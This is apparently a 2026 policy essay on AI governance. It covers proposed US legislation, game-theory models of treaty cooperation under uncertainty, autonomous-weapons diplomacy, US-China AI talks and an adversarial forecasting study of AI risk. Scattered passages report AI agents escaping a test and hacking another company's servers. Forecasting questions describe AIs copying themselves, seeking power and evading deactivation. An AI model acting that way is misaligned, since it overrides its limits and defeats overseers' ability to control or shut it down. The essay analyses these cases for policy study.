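Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to have an AI plan ready on their first day, including independent evaluation of AI systems. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without people in control. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, a joint committee, and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human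 control. Schumer's spokesperson also promised comprehensive legislation. On 23 November, 16 senators backed Schumer and six backed Van Hollen by one count, while most had not declared (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Even if Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, the most Hickenlooper expects, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans if every senator votes, as well as two-thirds of the House. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration "will veto anything enacted" and that a bipartisan approach was possible but not likely. Parthasarathy was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. The companies' renewed appeals on 30 November have not obviously helped.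 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic, though OpenAI's founders and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for limits of their own within hours.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would also raise the conceptual problem again. AI companies already use their models to help develop better ones, and Amodei distinguishes this from "full" self-improvement, which he considers dangerous. Whoever drafts the ban would have to specify how much human involvement a company needs to comply, and whether approving a plan that nobody can check counts as involvement. Congress has not yet come close enough to passing a law for these questions to matter.

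The prospect of a veto may even make Democrats less likely to settle on a precise definition. Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election. A bill that Trump is expected to veto can still show voters where the party stands, and its definition can be vague because no company would have to obey it.

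## How uncertainty about the danger hinders agreement between states

Opponents of a federal AI law argue that it would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones unaffected. A treaty could address that objection, but no authority can force a state to sign or comply, so a treaty will last only if each state does better by complying than by dropping out. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) works out when this holds for dangers with a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. The paper is mainly about climate change, but Barrett notes that the model also fits space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

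### When everyone knows the threshold

Suppose ten states can each pay up to 20 to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them 40, and everyone knows that a total of 100 will prevent it. If each state pays 10, none has a reason to pay less. A state that did would save at most 10 but lose 40, because the total would fall short. The agreement needs no sanctions because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" it.

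It is also stable for nobody to pay, because a state that paid alone would raise the total only to 20 and waste its money. Economists call this a coordination problem because more than one outcome is stable, everyone prefers the same one, and the states only need to settle on it together, much as drivers settle on one side of the road. Treaties are good at solving coordination problems but much worse at solving a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by shirking, whatever the others do.

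Barrett discusses an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six students played a similar game. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot held less than €120 at the end, each player had a 90% chance of losing any money they had left. Five of the ten groups fell short of €120. Barrett thinks this was almost certainly because the players were not allowed to talk.

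He argues that a treaty would have saved them, even if one player had threatened to leave it. The other five could pay €84 between them and leave the sixth to pay the remaining €36, which would leave that player with €4. Refusing to pay would be no better, since €40 with a 90% chance of losing it is also worth €4 on average. Staying in the treaty would leave the player with €20, so nobody would want to leave.

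### When nobody knows the threshold

Now suppose the total that the ten states need could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Each unit paid within that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A unit costs the state that pays it 1 but is worth only 0.4 to that state (1% of 40), so each state doesn't pay, even though it is worth 4 to the ten states together.

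The states would all be better off paying 15 each, which would remove the risk, than losing 40 each. But a state that drops out saves 15 and raises its own risk by 15 percentage points, which adds only 6 to its expected loss. The other states have the same incentive to drop out. Once the total paid falls below 50, paying one more unit does not reduce the risk, so the only stable outcome is that no state pays and the catastrophe happens.

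The width of the range determines which of the two games the states are playing. In this example, the game changes at a width of 40, where a unit is worth exactly what it costs the state that pays for it.

| What the states know | Value of the last unit to the state that pays it | Best stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 100, the loss is 40 | 40 | Each pays 10, no catastrophe |
| The threshold is 100, the loss is 20 or 60 with equal chances | 40 on average | Each pays 10, no catastrophe |
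| The threshold is between 85 and 115, the loss is 40 | 1.33 | Each pays 11.5, no catastrophe |
| The threshold is between 50 and 150, the loss is 40 | 0.4 | Nobody pays, catastrophe |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not hinder cooperation here, because a shirker still expects to lose 40 on average. If AI works like this, diplomats can reach an agreement even when experts disagree about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity or everyone. Agreement is harder if nobody can say how much restraint is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

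The average loss still matters. If each state would lose 400 in the catastrophe, a unit would be worth 4 to the state that paid it even in the widest range, and an agreement to pay 15 each would hold. Barrett accepts that if the possible losses had no upper limit, every country should do all it could on its own, but he doesn't assume that losses are unlimited. His model may therefore seem too pessimistic to people who are convinced that AI threatens extinction. It may also seem too pessimistic to those who notice how few states build frontier AI. If the ten states' original losses, 400 in total, fell on two states, a unit would be worth 2 to the payer, and an agreement to pay 75 each would hold as long as both could afford it.

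### What happened in the laboratory

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, published in PNAS in 2012. Students in groups of ten proposed a target for the group and announced what they meant to give, and then could buy chips for a common pool. Some groups knew that 150 chips would prevent a loss of €15 each. Others knew only a range for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), the loss (€10 to €20), or both.

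Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and not knowing the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed among groups that didn't know the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why countries agree on a collective goal to avoid dangerous climate change and then act as if the danger did not exist.

Barrett and Dannenberg later tested this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. As the theory predicts, collective action succeeded when uncertainty was small enough and failed when it was larger, with a sharp change in behaviour around the line. Science can therefore improve for years without helping states reach a treaty, until a further improvement suddenly makes one possible. In the example, narrowing the range from 100 to 50 would not save the agreement, but narrowing it further to 30 would.

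Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero for states to cooperate, which he thinks is impossible. How much uncertainty states can tolerate depends on the stakes. In the example, they can tolerate a margin of 20 on either side of 100. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a more hopeful finding from this literature, that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

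Students played these games for small sums. The results are good evidence that the mechanism is real, because the groups differed only in what they knew. The evidence is weaker for governments, which can renegotiate, threaten one another, and spend money on finding the threshold.

### Where AI departs from the model

It isn't clear whether the threshold for disaster with AI would be the level of capability at which people can no longer stop a system, the amount of testing that makes a system safe enough to use, or something else. States could still agree on a number, such as a limit on training compute, as they agreed to limit warming to two degrees. But only crossing the real threshold would cause a disaster. A state that trained a model slightly above the agreed limit would have little reason to expect one, so the agreement would need some other punishment to survive.

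AI also gives states another reason to break the agreement. In Barrett's game, a shirker only saves its contribution, but a state that builds advanced AI while others hold back may also gain a military or economic lead. If the lead is worth more than 30 to that state, even the agreement with a known threshold fails, because the 10 it saves and the lead it gains are together worth more than the 40 it loses. The lead would be worth nothing if the catastrophe killed everyone, so it would tempt only a government that thinks the catastrophe is survivable or unlikely.

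Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 1, losing is as bad as disaster. If two teams know exactly how capable each other is, the leader's safety level is

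safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1, with the lead measured on the same scale as safety. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or less.

The model also implies that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates Barrett's result that knowing more about the danger helps states agree. Inspectors who check whether a state is keeping its promises may provide that knowledge, but they may also reveal a close rival's capabilities, which can make states race harder.

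Even so, states can hardly do without inspection. Suppose a state in Barrett's game with a known threshold thinks each of the nine others is 85% likely to pay, and that nobody will make up a shortfall. The chance that all nine pay is then only 23%. Paying 10 to avoid a loss of 40 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25%, so the state pays nothing. This happens even though every state understands the danger and none intends to cheat. With only one other state, the chance would be 85%, and the state would pay.

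Barrett's states also share their uncertainty, whereas real governments disagree about the danger. If five of the ten states believed in it, they could pay 20 each, reach 100 by themselves, and still prefer that to losing 40, but four could not. A state that believes in the danger would save money by pretending to doubt it, as long as five others still paid, so other governments can't easily tell sincere scepticism from bargaining. Contributions to AI safety also may not add up as cuts in emissions do. If nine states hold back and the tenth builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of the nine has only delayed this.

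Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) accepts that governments have different interests and values, but argues that commentators underrate a simpler obstacle to agreement, which is that people mean different things by "AI". Some mean chatbots, while others mean superintelligent systems or ordinary statistical software. They also disagree about how much AI will change the world, and how fast. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest effect on the economy over decades, while Dario Amodei expects AI to transform nearly everything rapidly.

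Barrett's model shows why clearer words would not be enough. Even if states use the same words, want the same outcome and have no wish to harm one another, shared uncertainty about the threshold will still stop them from taking the action needed to achieve that outcome. Self-interest alone doesn't explain the failure either, since the same self-interested states would have kept the agreement if they had known the threshold.

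### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Governments have more experience debating human control of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2013, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to discuss these weapons. The British group Article 36 proposed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

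The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was vague. A soldier who steers a missile to its target has some control, as do an operator with 20 seconds to cancel a strike and a commander who approved a list of targets the day before. Governments could all endorse "meaningful" control while disagreeing about which of these people had it. The United States preferred its military's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that a commander can more easily meet long before the attack.

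In 2018 China favoured a ban on fully autonomous weapons but proposed an even more convenient definition of them. To qualify, a weapon had to be lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies want a weapon they cannot stop, so a ban based on this definition would have required China and other states to give up almost nothing.

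The vagueness was real, but governments also had reasons to prefer it. Agreement is harder still because the convention works by consensus and has more than 120 member states. If each of 120 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 30%.

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva finally agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even with a perfect definition of human control, a state might still be unwilling to be bound by it.

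The case is evidence against waiting for shared concepts, since governments agreed to start drafting before they had settled how much the result would commit them to. But it also gives little support for going ahead without them, because governments took 13 years to agree to begin. Barrett's model suggests one reason for the delay. Each small step toward autonomy gives an army some advantage, and no particular step is known to bring disaster.

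### What the United States and China have agreed

Two days before the Geneva decision, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on their own principle about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the second, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"; and in the third, nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation that a general has approved would break the first version but might satisfy the third. Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, had been more specific in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear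 weapons.

Talks between the United States and China on AI safety started badly. At their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie still opposes any deal that trades advanced chips for safety promises.

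When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI. Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails", though Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* points out that no standard guardrails exist. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not mention losing control of AI.

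Xi's summit in Washington in late September produced something more definite. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It also said both sides would call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government confirmed the channel in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details.

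Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. By mid-November, EconoTimes had still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In a 10 November speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

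Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into its definition. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

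The two countries can set up a warning channel and exchange testing methods without slowing down, so neither has to trust the other very much or know where the danger begins. Under Barrett's theory, we would expect states to agree on such measures first. Getting either government to give up something valuable is harder, and the signs are poor. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.

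### Whether they describe the same danger

The US and Chinese governments use very similar language about controlling AI. Xi said in Washington that AI's development should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

Xi and Bessent describe the source of the danger differently. Xi presents it as a problem that countries should manage together, and in July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Bessent also talks about shared risks, but he warns of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. He thinks the best defence against them is for American laboratories to stay ahead. This worry is largely about misuse and rivalry rather than loss of control.

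Trump's position on AI is further from Xi's than Bessent's is. The day after the September summit, Trump again called fears that AI would kill everyone a hoax and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he would rather not combine the two countries' AI efforts because "we're leading by a lot". Bessent negotiated the channel, but Trump can ignore it, so it is hard to know which man speaks for American policy.

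Self-interest alone could also explain both positions. A country that thinks it is ahead has reason to refuse limits on AI development, and one that is behind has reason to recommend them. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted before one of the meetings that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and he recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it fears losing its lead. Each side therefore discounts the other's warnings, much as politicians in Washington discount those of AI companies.

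This suspicion could be tested. If China overtook the United States and Xi kept asking for joint rules, his concern would look more genuine. In the meantime, Beijing could make a significant concession, such as giving foreign testers access to its most capable models. Washington could do the same. Neither has done so. Distrust could explain this, but the two governments may also not know how much caution would be enough and see no point in making sacrifices for precautions that fall short.

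The choice of negotiators adds a further difficulty. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks because they meet often and have a stable channel, and the talks are likely to lean toward export controls and the governance of models. Officials who work mostly on tariffs and chips may be good at striking bargains, but they are less likely to notice that the other delegation means something different by "control".

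Diplomats sometimes prefer ambiguous terms. After the May summit, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their statements and found that they meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity" because each government could claim success at home. The term "super intelligence" may be useful in the same way. Xi could accept it as Trump's word for AI without conceding anything about machines that surpass people, and Trump could accept a dialogue about it without conceding that such machines are dangerous.

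The ambiguity is less useful in an alert channel, because someone has to decide quickly whether to send an alert. Suppose agents at a Chinese company broke out of a test and into servers in Singapore, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company stopped them within a day. An alert would reveal what the company's models can do and might look like a confession to a cyberattack. Beijing could decide in good faith that a contained accident was not a "serious incident". If Washington found out later, it could just as sincerely conclude that Beijing had broken its word. A list of two or three examples that both governments agree to report would make such a misunderstanding much less likely, and they could write it without agreeing on what superintelligence is. Trump and Xi have another chance to ask for such a list in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

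## Ways of clarifying the problem

A short list of reportable incidents would settle one narrow question for two governments. Some researchers have asked for much more clarity than that before anyone writes laws. They treat confusion about advanced AI as a research problem to be worked on directly.

### The case for clarity first

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the name "disentanglement research" to work that takes a question too poorly defined for any established method, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI, and breaks it into questions that an economist or a lawyer could study. Flynn considered Bostrom exceptionally good at this and thought far too few people could do it. He argued that until this research progressed, nobody could responsibly tell a government whether to set up a national AI laboratory or make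 developers strictly liable for accidents, and that a wrong answer would be hard to undo. He therefore advised most people interested in AI policy to build skills and influence so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. He no longer endorses this argument.

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said he often couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would make things better or worse. For example, strict regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might put countries that take fewer precautions in the lead.

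Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by one. Adopting it lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. If policymakers could first find out which case was true, and adopted the policy only if it helped, the average reduction would be 0.6 points. Tripling the expected benefit is a good reason to fund research into the question, if the research can provide the answer in time.

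Maas, who later collected the 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, asked in 2022 how much clarity the field needs. He distinguished strategic clarity (a detailed account of the problem, the options and how a given action would help) from strategic consensus, where nearly everyone accepts the same account, and strategic coherence, where groups with different plans don't undermine each other's work. Maas thought the field needed at least one clear account but might do better with several than with a consensus. The American fight over pre-emption is an example of clarity without coherence. Supporters of a single federal law and defenders of California's law both had clear plans in 2026, but each plan got in the way of the other.

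One reader, drawing on experience of the medical establishment, objected to Flynn's approach on the grounds that people learn how complex organisations such as governments and companies work mostly from the inside. If ten clever outsiders reasoned about medicine from first principles, an experienced insider could refute their hypotheses in minutes. The Senate talks of 2026 give this objection some support, since they stalled partly over who would run the tests, which a theorist of superintelligence probably wouldn't predict.

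Muehlhauser also proposed policies before the problem was fully clear. His *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (April 2023) included licences for frontier developers and mandatory incident reports.

### Separating the arguments

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, separates six arguments that people had been conflating under the general claim that advanced AI is dangerous. The second column of the table is an interpretation.

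| Argument | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence will single-mindedly maximise something, and almost anything pursued that way is dangerous | Evidence that very capable AIs need not behave like maximisers |
| Even people who knew exactly what goal they wanted could not reliably give it to a superintelligence | A training method that reliably instils a chosen goal |
| Ordinary machine learning may produce AIs that run much of the world before anyone can align them | Alignment methods that keep pace with AI's abilities |
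| No human is safe enough to be given the power that such an AI would provide | Institutions that keep the power divided |
| People may use AI to cause a catastrophe, or it may expose existing weaknesses | Strong defences against misuse |
| AI will change the world so much that it is worth learning to steer it, whatever the details | Evidence that its effects will be modest, or that nobody can steer them |

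A legislator could use this list to ask a witness which argument she is making, since the answer affects policy. If the second argument is the main worry, it might make sense to let one careful company build the first superintelligence. The fourth argument counts against this even if the company solves every technical problem. A critic who shows that AIs won't be single-minded maximisers has answered the first argument but hasn't addressed misuse.

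Ngo was uneasy about how many arguments he had found. Several arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but people in a field may be rationalising if they keep their conclusion while their reasons for it change. He also allowed that a subject this complicated might need several lines of thought. His list can't settle which explanation is right, because he sorted the arguments without weighing them. The six arguments are also not fully independent, since the first three all depend on AIs ending up with goals that people did not intend.

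### Mapping the hypotheses

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah collected disputed claims from published work and discussions, and drew a diagram with arrows from the claims to the scenarios and research programmes they support. One such claim is that developers will have strong incentives to build unified agents. For a reader who accepts it, the arrows lead to worries about what those agents pursue. A reader who rejects it may end up at a future in which many specialised AI services do the work and none of them needs wide-ranging goals. Two researchers who disagree about which project to fund can use the diagram to find which claims they disagree on.

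Cottier and Shah's diagram left out premises that they thought safety researchers mostly accepted, such as the thesis that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. This kept the diagram readable, but a sceptic from outside the field might not find her main objection on it.

Cottier and several others later turned the diagram into a computer model, described in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022). Users enter their own probabilities, and the software calculates what these imply for outcomes such as losing control. This resembles Carlsmith's calculation, but it has branches instead of a single chain, so several routes to disaster can add to the total. The drawback is that it needs many estimates. A yes-or-no claim that depends on three others requires eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a claim that depends on six requires 64. Most people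 will have to invent many of these numbers, so the precise total may look better supported than it is.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for simplified networks of forecasting questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. Interviews with 24 experts and skilled forecasters produced 75 questions. Superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own view of the chance of extinction. The average question that would resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Asking people directly what would change their minds seems worthwhile, although the resulting questions could still tell them little if the popular ones were poor.

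### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

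The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call, both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

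| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, a change happening outside the project just after the release of GPT-4.

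The two sides seemed to understand each other's arguments. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the ones the other side gave. The sceptics could explain why AIs with different goals might all seek resources, and the concerned group could explain why killing every human would be hard. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and understanding a view may take more than being able to summarise the arguments for it.

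Interests don't obviously explain the gap either. The project paid participants by the hour regardless of what they concluded, although a safety researcher might find it awkward to decide that her field was unnecessary. These 22 people could state each other's case and had little apparent reason to deceive one another, but their medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. This suggests that a lasting disagreement need not come from confusion or self-interest.

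However, the project did not quite measure disagreement about control. It counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed to a population below one million, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that took power permanently but kept eight billion people healthy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive.

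### The cruxes and how little they explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The table gives the median answers for seven of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
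|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
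| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not find them by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points.

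Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without the finding by their probabilities gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure changes on a logarithmic scale, expect the question to remove only 5.35% of the disagreement, though it was one of the best that 22 people could find in eight weeks.

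Even that small average reduction happens only because Blake considers an alarming result from METR less likely than Yael does. Using Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect evidence to move her in a direction she can predict.

Later events have shown how hard it can be to tell whether a crux has happened. The project's examples of power-seeking included hacking, and OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. OpenAI stopped them, but stopping a group of agents may not count as trying to disable the AI system behind them. If it does count, the median sceptic should now put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.2%, and the median concerned participant at 30%. The sceptics' odds would be 1.7 times as high as if the event had not happened, and the concerned group's twice as high. The two groups would have responded to the evidence in almost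 the same way, but the gap between their probabilities would have grown.

Mandatory testing is among the most popular proposals for controlling AI, but the median participant on each side said it would make no difference to the risk (last row of the table). This doesn't show that testing is useless, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question, and a law might pass only if AI had already become more alarming, which would offset the law's benefit. Participants may also have misjudged how their estimates would change. Concerned participants often did not expect particular policies to change their estimates much, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of growing political attention.

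For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Alignment researchers' views mattered most to the concerned group and not at all to the median sceptic, so learning whether those views had changed would be expected to push the two sides further apart. Someone who wants to persuade sceptics may do better by convincing a few respected superforecasters than by writing another paper on alignment.

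### What lay underneath the estimates

The two groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought AI would probably exceed humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). They also gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low well-being within the next thousand years (30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group). They disagreed mainly about timing. Participants were also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which is closer to the control problem than extinction is. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

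Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the remaining gap to general beliefs about the world. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a theory beyond the available evidence.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests using two numbers to show this kind of difference. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that might or might not have a star. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which CSET calls belief, and at most four in six, which it calls plausibility. CSET would report both numbers because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only a little from chance. A sceptic who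 counts only demonstrated dangers and a worrier who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out could then see that they were judging the same evidence. But a minister would still have to choose which number to act on if a policy made sense at four in six but not at one in six.

Sometimes a difference in risk estimates doesn't change which policy is justified. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. If such a catastrophe counts as the harm in the earlier cost-benefit example, both medians are above the 0.5% at which the measure became worthwhile. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event were both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policy.

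The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology several decades ahead, and the conditional estimates were unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about AIs killing increasing numbers of people, their median answer was that this would make them more worried. When they spent an hour on it, their median answer was that it would make them less worried. The finding that long discussion changed little therefore deserves more trust than the exact figures.

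### Later tests

Officials could use forecasting records to decide whom to believe if accurate forecasters consistently took one side, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament they did not. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's analysis of the 38 questions out of 172 that had resolved, reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. The experts did better on these benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

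By spring 2026, superforecasters' expectations of AI were close to experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, their median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. AI's progress may have done more than debate to bring them together. But the two sides in 2023 disagreed about catastrophe even though both thought powerful AI was likely this century, so agreement about capabilities may not settle that disagreement.

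Researchers in other fields don't often convert their opponents either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

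People who know less about a subject change their minds about it more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed "unimpeded" rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. A good event can evidently change a public audience's mind, but the researchers could not tell whether 70% was closer to the truth.

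It is easier to test whether debate helps people judge claims when the right answers are known. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between AIs or advice from a single AI. Among judges with little confidence in their initial view, 76.7% were right after a debate and 56.4% after advice from a single AI. Debate helped judges with sceptical and mainstream views of COVID-19 about equally. This is encouraging for disputes about what an AI agent did on a particular night, but nobody can yet check predictions about whether people will control AI in 2100.

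### Three scientific panels

Governments have mostly turned to panels of experts to review the evidence and report what is known. Thirty countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent researchers write it. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations comment on the text but don't control it.

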